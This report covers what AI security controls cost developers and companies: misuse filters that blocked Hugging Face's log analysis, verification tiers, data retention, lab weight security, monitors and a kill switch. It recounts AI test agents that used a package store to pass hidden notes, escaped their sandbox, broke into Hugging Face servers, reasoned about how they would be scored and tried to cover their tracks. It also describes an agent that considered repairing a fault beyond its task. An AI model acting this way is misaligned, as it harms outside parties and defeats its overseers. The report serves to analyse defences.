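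His main example comes from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the company wanted language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work.

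This was a false positive under Anthropic's own categories, which treat log analysis and incident response as benign uses. But the log was full of material from the prohibited category, which helps explain the mistake. Because a filter's mistakes are concentrated on text that resembles an attack, a low average rate of wrong blocks is a poor guide to how often any particular user will be blocked. A filter might block one ordinary request in 2,000 and still block most of an incident responder's requests.

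The evidence for the rest of Bianco's argument is weaker. He writes that switching models delayed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention a delay. It says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the company kept stolen credentials and attack data in-house by running the model itself. The attack also came from an OpenAI test in which the guardrails had been deliberately removed, as Bianco notes, and not from a criminal who had chosen an unrestricted model. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

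Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates across frontier models. That suggests Hugging Face was not alone, but one detailed case and a general report can't establish how much work defenders lose. Recording refusals, as Bianco advises, would help to measure that loss.

The value of these filters depends largely on how far hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic said in June that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. If Anthropic is right, the filter denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere. As the gap closes, that benefit shrinks, but defenders lose just as much work to mistaken blocks. Anthropic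 partly accepts this reasoning, because it aims to let Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find.

The company tells frustrated users that the wide margin lets everyone else get the model sooner, and that it will keep making the classifiers more precise. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer versions with fewer restrictions to verified defenders.

### Fewer restrictions for verified users

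Verification gives the provider evidence that isn't in the text. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests for working exploits, of which 9,900 come from professionals and 100 from attackers. If it can't tell them apart, it has to block all 10,000 to stop the 100. Now suppose it verifies the people behind 80% of the professional requests, and an attacker uses a stolen verified account for one request. The provider can then allow 7,920 legitimate requests at the cost of one harmful one. The other 1,980 professional requests remain blocked. (All these numbers are invented.)

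Under OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, standard users get standard safeguards, while approved users get "reduced refusals" on certain models. Anthropic's equivalent has had three tiers since October 2026, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults, companies and governments | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
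| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses only | Advanced authorised security tests, vulnerability research |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

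OpenAI applies its strictest limits to its strongest models. It delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra after the model showed what Axios calls critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user belongs to a workspace that OpenAI has also approved for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, and Red must be switched on for the request. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red. An independent malware analyst can therefore get fewer refusals from OpenAI's older and smaller models but, with rare exceptions, not from Astra.

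Neither company mentions an application fee in its instructions, so the main burden is preparation and waiting. For Defense Access, Anthropic verifies the applicant's identity and requires multi-factor authentication and API keys that are replaced at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is currently pushing the longer reviews past their target. It has no target time for Specialized Access, where it reviews each organisation with the US government.

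Even two days may be too long for a company already under attack. The intruders at Hugging Face moved through several internal systems over a weekend. A security team that might need these tiers should apply before an incident, and Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready on in-house computers. Both companies warn that some permitted work will still be blocked even after approval.

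The rules exclude some legitimate users. Freelance penetration testers can't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for the tier that covers their main job. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a published vulnerability credit can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it registered at least a year ago, has two certified testers, and can show recent client work. OpenAI doesn't allow companies to build Daybreak into products for their customers. Anthropic accepts applications for some customer services, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

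These exclusions arise because a provider has to verify people through evidence such as registrations, certificates and past clients, which established firms have and newcomers don't. Verified accounts are also valuable to thieves, which is one reason for the strict rules on keys. Anthropic reports misuse that involved stolen customer credentials and says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. But many customers don't want their provider to keep any record of what they send.

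### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because their prompts can contain confidential records. A misuse filter can still check each exchange as it happens, but it can't compare the exchange with earlier ones.

Some attacks can be seen only through that comparison. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the filter, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of 500 will succeed. A provider could catch the crudest version of this attack by counting each account's blocked requests, without storing any text. Anthropic's case for keeping the text is stronger for espionage or extortion campaigns spread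 over many requests that may each look ordinary.

In February 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap included a goal on the trade-off between zero data retention and misuse detection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records the company's view that offering zero retention to every customer "would greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts". The company promised an internal report by 1 April, followed within six weeks by a new public goal or an announcement that there would be none. It finished the report on 29 March. On 5 May, it removed the entry and announced that it would not set a new goal, because it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models and thought other internal processes would keep the work moving. The announcement met Anthropic's commitment, but customers still didn't know what the policy would be.

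On 9 June, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days on every platform, even for customers with existing zero-retention agreements. By default, no employee can read the records. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's prediction that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also expected a risk to its business if competitors did not follow.

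OpenAI did not follow, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reaffirmed the option in August while accepting that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for such patterns automatically. OpenAI requires customers who use both Private Safety Processing and zero retention to provide storage that they control.

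In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar compromise, in which customers would be able to keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for internal business applications. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the start of a public beta in November. According to Metz, Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored records and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds signs of an attack, but only the customer can read the conversations behind the alert. Customers pay only their cloud provider's storage and transfer fees for the system.

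This arrangement suits a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue agent, because its own staff can investigate. It offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, because the customer decides what to do about the alert. An attacker who spreads a campaign over several companies' accounts may also be harder to find when each company holds its own records.

Customers who want looser cyber filters have less choice about whether their data is retained. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its verification programme, unless the organisation already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Daybreak approval does not include zero retention, and a company that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must first set up Private Safety Processing.

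## What stricter security costs AI developers in their own research

Developers of frontier models have more to protect than the companies that use them. Attackers could copy or alter a model's weights. Developers also run agents that are more capable than any on sale, often before anyone knows how they behave. Slower and more restricted research reduces these risks, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays for that reason.

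### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
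| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The budget grows a hundredfold between the last two levels. For SL5, Nevo and colleagues recommend completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. They expected this to require years of further work and probably help from national security agencies.

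Disconnecting a network from the internet, or air-gapping it, conflicts with the way AI researchers work. A researcher who could normally install a software library in a minute has to wait while someone obtains a copy, inspects it and carries it in. If each of 1,000 researchers needs one such import a week and loses two hours to it, the developer loses the work of 50 full-time people. Coding agents would also lose access to online documentation and outside services. A model that answers customers needs some connection to the outside, so a developer can't isolate every copy of the weights.

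Limiting the number of people with access has a similar drawback. Suppose 500 employees can copy the weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bribed, coerced or hacked in a given year. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is about 39%. If only 20 employees can copy the weights, the chance falls to 2%, but the other 480 have to ask a colleague whenever they need the weights for an experiment.

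### Anthropic's trial of research under extreme security

In February 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap listed a "mock secure research environment" among several candidate projects. This would be a very small copy of the company's main workflows, with isolated networks, a few permitted remote connections and similarly strict physical security. Anthropic wanted to learn what such an environment would look like and how it would affect productivity. By 2 April it had chosen this project and another on verifying model outputs. It promised an inventory of the necessary components, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May.

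On 5 May, Anthropic postponed that deadline to 30 September. It wanted the people involved to work first on a broad programme of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. If so, the strongest protection would come too late for the models that most needed it, and working on it would delay protection that could be ready sooner.

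In October, Anthropic announced that it had broadly achieved the project's aims. Staff had spent most of their effort building test environments and running workloads in them to find out how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. They had also looked at the systems that would take longest to adapt for an air-gapped network. Anthropic had begun using controls from its inventory and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security, although the original plan included it.

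The update gives no figure for lost productivity, the main thing the test environments were built to measure. Anthropic also did not publish the inventory, the analysis of costs and timelines, or a list of the workloads it tested, and it did not revisit its doubts from May. It omits some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable for a list of controls. But an attacker would learn little from knowing that isolated research runs, say, 30% slower, while other developers could use the number to decide whether to try isolation.

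Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by 30 November Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The company plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. Isolating only some of the work could slow research much less than isolating all of it. If isolated work were 30% slower, moving everyone would reduce the company's research output by 30%, but moving only the tenth of the work that uses the most sensitive weights would reduce it by 3%. The smaller loss depends on keeping those weights out of the other nine-tenths.

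### Protecting the weights without isolating everyone

Another of Anthropic's February candidates was a pilot in which staff would use models only through a software interface, even for research and training. A researcher would send a request to a program that holds the weights and receive the result. That suits people who test a model's answers, but it is harder for people who study the numbers inside a model or change how it learns, because someone has to add a new function to the interface for each kind of experiment.

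Confidential computing prevents even an administrator with full control of the machine from reading the weights. The processor keeps them encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area. A separate server releases the key only after checking a signed statement from the chip about which software is running. A flaw in the approved software could still leak the weights. The check works best with software that rarely changes, but researchers may edit their code many times a day, and each edit would need a new approval or a looser rule about which programs qualify. Anthropic listed a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, but chose neither that study nor the interface pilot in April.

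Limiting how fast data can leave a network makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, yet the same connection could carry more than 100,000 words of text every second. Researchers who only read a model's answers would never notice the limit, but a team that moves training data or whole models between sites would. A thief could cut the copying time to about six days by storing each weight in half a byte, which makes the model slightly worse, so someone still has to monitor the traffic. Anthropic described limits of this kind in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

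None of these methods would reveal that an intruder had altered or replaced a model. Inference verification, which Anthropic first called "provable inference", is meant to detect such changes by checking that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. A developer could, for example, rerun a random sample of requests on a trusted copy and compare the answers. Rechecking one output in 1,000 would add about 0.1% more computation, and if an intruder had changed 5,000 outputs, the developer would have a more than 99% chance of rechecking at least one of them.

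Anthropic has not published its prototype's method or running cost. The prototype works on the systems that serve customers, and the company now signs all its internal token traffic, the text its models read and write. So far this has caught one rare, harmless fault. That is some evidence that the checks detect small errors, but not that they would catch a skilled attacker. Verification also does not protect against theft, because the original model still produces genuine outputs after someone copies it. If an attacker corrupts the training, the outputs will match the corrupted weights and pass the check.

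### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents inside OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity.

Agents in the tests were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They could install software from an internal package store, which had its own internet connection. Some agents found they could use the store to leave notes for one another, and later to get online. They then searched outside services for help with their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published alongside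 its summary.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI attributes part of the agents' persistence to their frequent reasoning about how the test would score them. Most already had the answer they needed but believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

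The test also contained many tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents had no acceptable way to give up, so they kept trying, and some took actions well outside their instructions. Letting agents report that a task seems impossible would have few drawbacks, although some would presumably give up too early.

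### The choices that kept research moving

Several earlier decisions had made research easier or cheaper and also made the incident possible:

- **The package store.** Many workloads needed extra software, so OpenAI gave them access to the store and, by design, one shared set of credentials. With those credentials agents could leave notes without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility" as it understood the threat at the time.
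- **Partial monitoring.** OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not apply it to every run in which a model used tools.
- **The alert of 27 June.** A security tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the store to pass messages, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **The restart of 7 July.** On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the store. It took the store offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations two days later. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

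OpenAI does not give speed as its reason for the last two decisions, but both kept the evaluations running. It also turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because with them on it could not have measured what the models were able to do. In late May, an internal team had seen agents passing notes and reaching the internet, but the leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was, a communication failure that saved no time.

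The June decision looks worse in hindsight than it was, because security teams receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Even so, a small chance of an escape would have justified stopping. Suppose OpenAI would have lost one day of work by halting on 27 June, and 14 days of comparable work if there was an escape. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above one in 14, or about 7%. This counts only OpenAI's lost time, and including the harm to Hugging Face would lower the threshold.

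### Pauses and delays

The incident and later ones led to a series of pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the source for the two-week pause in the table below, and the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) is the source for the end of the hold on its largest training run. OpenAI disclosed the September pause in an incident report, and announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, in a post of 9 November. Anthropic described its own halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Its chief executive set out the measures of 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and called them first steps towards following the legislation he proposes.

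The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters carried the report on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| When (2026) | Measure | Time it cost |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| July–August | OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, at most 40 days after it discovered the incident |
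| August | Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI pauses certain training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools | About 6 to 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported |
| November | OpenAI introduces Control Room | Not published |
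| November | Anthropic delays the training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic tries out a wait before a more capable new model may help develop its successors | 14 days per model |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.)

Adding these figures up would overstate the loss, because some of the pauses overlapped and none stopped all research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and customer-facing work continued during the first pause. The length of a pause can also understate the disruption. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed the workloads one by one before letting them resume, and moved safety research to the new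 secure environments first. On 18 August, many workloads for its upcoming Astra model were still waiting. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays" but gives no amount.

OpenAI says its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. (Inference is running a model, as opposed to training it.) Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the short pieces of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. The 20% figure is about 20 times Anthropic's 1% estimate for its misuse filter, though the monitor does a different job. The effect on OpenAI's research budget is unknown, because the company did not say how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference, its total inference computing would rise by 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI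 puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

### Stopping a run within 35 seconds

OpenAI's new procedures had a serious test in September, when an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

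In August OpenAI had announced that its teams were expected to pause a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. Either this alert had a lower priority or the rule failed in its second month. OpenAI then paused certain training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The only reported end date for the pause is 1 October, when training resumed with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

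Control Room lets a researcher or a monitor cancel a research job. Every job gets an identification number, and when it requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If the job has been cancelled, the software rejects the request, so the job gets no more output whatever its own code does. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check there because researchers write and change the code of their own experiments all the time, whereas all the experiments depend on the same few systems for running models. Every job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe to run.

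OpenAI expects a job to continue for at most 35 seconds after an order to stop. This delay is a small concession to efficiency, because the software stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room had existed in September and the monitor had ordered the stop itself, the run could have ended within 16 minutes instead of after more than two and a half hours. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would have taken about 260 actions instead of more than 2,500. Only about ten of those 260 would have come during the 35-second stop, so faster detection would now help much more than a faster stop. If a person has to decide first and takes an hour, Control Room does not shorten that delay.

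The system itself slows research. If it breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers. OpenAI used this setting for frontier research in November and planned to extend it to the rest. With 99.9% availability, research would stop for almost nine hours a year. False alarms will also stop some harmless jobs, and researchers have to spend time on safety cases. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Without those, outsiders can't compare the research time lost with the security gained.

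### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The delay did not follow an incident. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue.

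Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that measure, Anthropic gave up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese one. METR estimated that Anthropic now improves its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so losing six weeks now would set it back about as much as losing twelve weeks would have then.

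That is an upper estimate, because the company keeps working during the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. Some of what they learn will probably improve the next training run. Investors showed no alarm. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

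The benefits of stricter security are even harder to measure than the drawbacks. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but nobody can tell how much safer the model weights are without knowing how serious those issues were. The company is also replacing outside software with its own, which removes a route for attackers but leaves Anthropic to maintain the replacements.

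The 14-day rule would apply after Anthropic trains a model that advances its capabilities. During that period, staff could not use the model to develop more powerful ones, which would give researchers time to examine it first. Staff could use it for security and alignment work as soon as the company approved it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic describes the rule as an experiment. The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislation to require.

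Researchers can keep using the previous model during the two-week wait, so they may lose less than two weeks of progress. They lose the equivalent of 1.4 days of work if the new model would make them 10% more productive, and the full 14 days if it would double their productivity. The rule therefore slows research most when the new model is a large improvement, which is also when a careful examination is most valuable.

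Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Neither restriction has a published end date.

### Safeguards that developers switch off internally

Two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, argue that the most capable models often have the least protection around them. In the Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan said that models inside the laboratories have not necessarily been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not name any. Another difficulty, according to his colleague Sam Manning, is that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried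 to cover their tracks.

Both companies had already acknowledged part of this. OpenAI stated that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models broke into three companies during cyber evaluations that ran without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. These admissions confirm the claim for cyber evaluations but are weaker evidence about everyday use inside the companies. Before July, OpenAI monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, though with gaps. Before it brought back an internal model built for long tasks, it added a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to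 be of low severity.

Developers have a reason to turn off some safeguards during testing. A filter that blocks exploit code would make a dangerous model look harmless in a test of hacking ability, and the developer might then release it with too little protection. This reason applies only to safeguards that block the model's answers. A monitor that stops the run when it detects activity outside the test environment does not distort the measurement. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails the company uses for customers would have classified the July activity as unsafe. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring in every evaluation and reinforcement learning run that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

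Monitoring also protects against mistakes by the people who set up a test. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, an outside testing firm, Irregular, had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and the invented name of one target happened to match a real web address. A model in such a test can attack a real company while treating it as fictional, so an instruction to stay within the test would not have stopped it.

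## How an organisation decides how much risk to accept

No set of controls removes all the risk, and most controls also prevent some useful work, so an organisation has to decide when to stop adding them. OpenAI made several of its decisions only after its agents had broken into another company, but a company that uses agents can usually decide for each agent before an incident.

### Four questions about one agent

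In July 2026 Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, published the four questions his team asks about each proposed agent:

1. What does it read that an attacker could have written or altered?
2. What actions can it take, and under whose identity?
3. What is its blast radius? He multiplies scope (one file or the whole organisation) by severity (a nuisance or a serious incident).
4. What can the company observe? It should be able to tell the agent's actions from the user's, in the same system where its security staff investigate everything else.

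The aim is to find the conditions under which the company would approve the agent. If the agent reads no untrusted content, Clinton considers the risk specific to agents near zero and advises moving quickly. That slightly understates the risk, because an agent can go beyond its task even without an attacker.

His main example is the agent that helps Anthropic's engineers with technical incidents.

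| Question | Clinton's answer |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None, because it reads only Anthropic's own logs and internal chat |
| Actions | It can read widely but write only new documents and chat messages. It can't edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside addresses |
| Blast radius | Some mildly sensitive log lines appear in a chat channel that is already restricted |
| Observability | The security team's monitoring system receives every action, so anything unexpected would surface within minutes |

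Anthropic accepted this risk. Other companies should check the first answer before copying it, because logs often record text from outsiders, such as search terms typed into a website. An attacker could hide instructions in that text.

These answers were tested when the agent later asked a second agent for a fix. Nothing had changed except the first agent's model, which went from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. In its recorded reasoning, the first agent noted that it had finished its task and that no person had arrived, and then considered repairing the fault itself.

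The answer about actions was still accurate because the agent had only sent a chat message, but the blast radius was larger than the team had written down. Clinton's new worst case is a code change uploaded for review that contains a line from the production logs. He concludes that companies should limit access without relying on what today's model seems able to do.

Many companies would struggle to answer the question about observability. More than two-thirds can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026). In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, 47% of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all the agents in their company. Okta sells identity management software, so it benefits from concern about this problem.

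### Three ways to run the same agents

The four questions describe the risk but don't show whether the work is worth it. For that, a company can estimate the net value of each set-up over a year:

net value = work done − cost of controls − (probability of an incident × loss)

Suppose a company's agents handle customer records, and a serious leak would cost it $5 million. The company is considering three set-ups. All the figures in this example are invented.

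| Set-up | Work done | Cost of controls | Yearly chance of a leak | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | $600,000 | $0 | 8% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Confined | $520,000 | $40,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $380,000 |
| Strict approval | $300,000 | $60,000 | 0.5% | $25,000 | $215,000 |

Confining the agents costs $120,000 in lost work and controls and lowers the expected loss by $300,000. Moving from confinement to strict approval costs another $240,000 but lowers the expected loss by only $75,000, so the safest set-up is worth $15,000 more than the most dangerous one.

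A company can easily overstate the value of its agents' work. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* describes an organisation where AI adoption appeared to be 88%, but fewer than one in 5,000 sessions produced better work. If the agents' work were worth half as much as the company thinks, open access would lose $100,000 a year. Confinement would still gain the most, at $120,000, followed by strict approval at $65,000.

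### When the probabilities are guesses

The 8% chance of a leak is an estimate, and the true figure could be 3% or 20%. The next table shows the net values if all three estimated probabilities are divided by four or multiplied by four.

| Set-up | A quarter of the estimates | As estimated | Four times the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | $500,000 | $200,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Confined | $455,000 | $380,000 | $80,000 |
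| Strict approval | $234,000 | $215,000 | $140,000 |

Each set-up ranks first in one column. Confinement is the best choice as long as the true probabilities are between 0.4 and 3.2 times the estimates, so the company can choose correctly even if its estimates are quite far off.

A company that considers the three columns equally likely can average them. On average, confinement is worth $305,000, strict approval is worth $196,000, and open access loses $100,000. Open access loses money because the average of 2%, 8% and 32% is 14%, well above the middle guess of 8%. A company that uses only its middle guess will underestimate risks it knows little about.

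An error can also affect one set-up more than the others. If confinement lowered the chance of a leak only to 5.5%, perhaps because the egress allow-list included a popular file-sharing site, strict approval would be better. The company would therefore learn more by hiring someone to attack the confined set-up than by debating the 8% figure.

An organisation can't reliably estimate its risk of a leak from its own history alone. Three years without a leak would happen 94% of the time if the yearly chance were 2%, and 78% of the time if it were 8%.

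Industry surveys don't help much either. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports that 98% of organisations have had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Rubrik, which sells data recovery, supported the study. Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, reports in *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. This measurably affected the business at 29% of organisations, and the other 36% caught it in time. Both surveys cover a wide range of events, and neither shows how often a company loses $5 million.

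The size of the loss is uncertain too. In a survey commissioned by the security company Thales, only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was (Fortune, 2026). The others can't say with much confidence what a leak would expose.

It also matters whose estimates the company uses. In a survey by the security vendor Heimdal, 29% of senior American executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it. The staff may be too pessimistic, but they are closer to the failures, so the company should at least ask for their estimate before it settles on 2%.

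### The 37% rule

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. The expected loss is then vL. If the company spends z, the chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the net benefit is:

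[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The model assumes that each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before. The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The best amount to spend on security depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk. In one simple model, an attack succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing and S = v/(αz + 1) if it spends z, where a larger α means that spending lowers the risk faster. If L is the loss from a successful attack, the best amount to spend is (√(αvL) − 1)/α. As a share of vL, the expected loss with no spending, this is largest when αvL = 4, where it equals 25%. If α is 0.00001, L is $400,000 and every attack would succeed with no spending, the company should spend $100,000, which halves its expected loss. If only half of attacks would succeed, it should spend about $41,000, or 21% of an expected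 loss of $200,000.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of such functions, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. The share is highest when protection is moderately effective, because ineffective protection isn't worth much spending and very effective protection requires little.

In the example with three set-ups, open access has an expected loss of $400,000, so the ceiling is about $147,000. Confinement costs $120,000 ($40,000 in controls and $80,000 in lost work), which is within the ceiling. Strict approval costs $360,000 ($60,000 in controls and $300,000 in lost work), which is far above it. If the company counted only its security budget, strict approval would seem to be well under the ceiling, with room for more spending. Gordon and Loeb write about money invested in security, so anyone applying their rule to agents has to add the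 lost work.

They also found that the most vulnerable information isn't always worth spending the most to protect. In one of their examples, protection pays only if between roughly 10% and 70% of attacks would succeed without it. Above that range, protection costs too much for what it achieves. A company in that position might do better to keep its agents away from the data.

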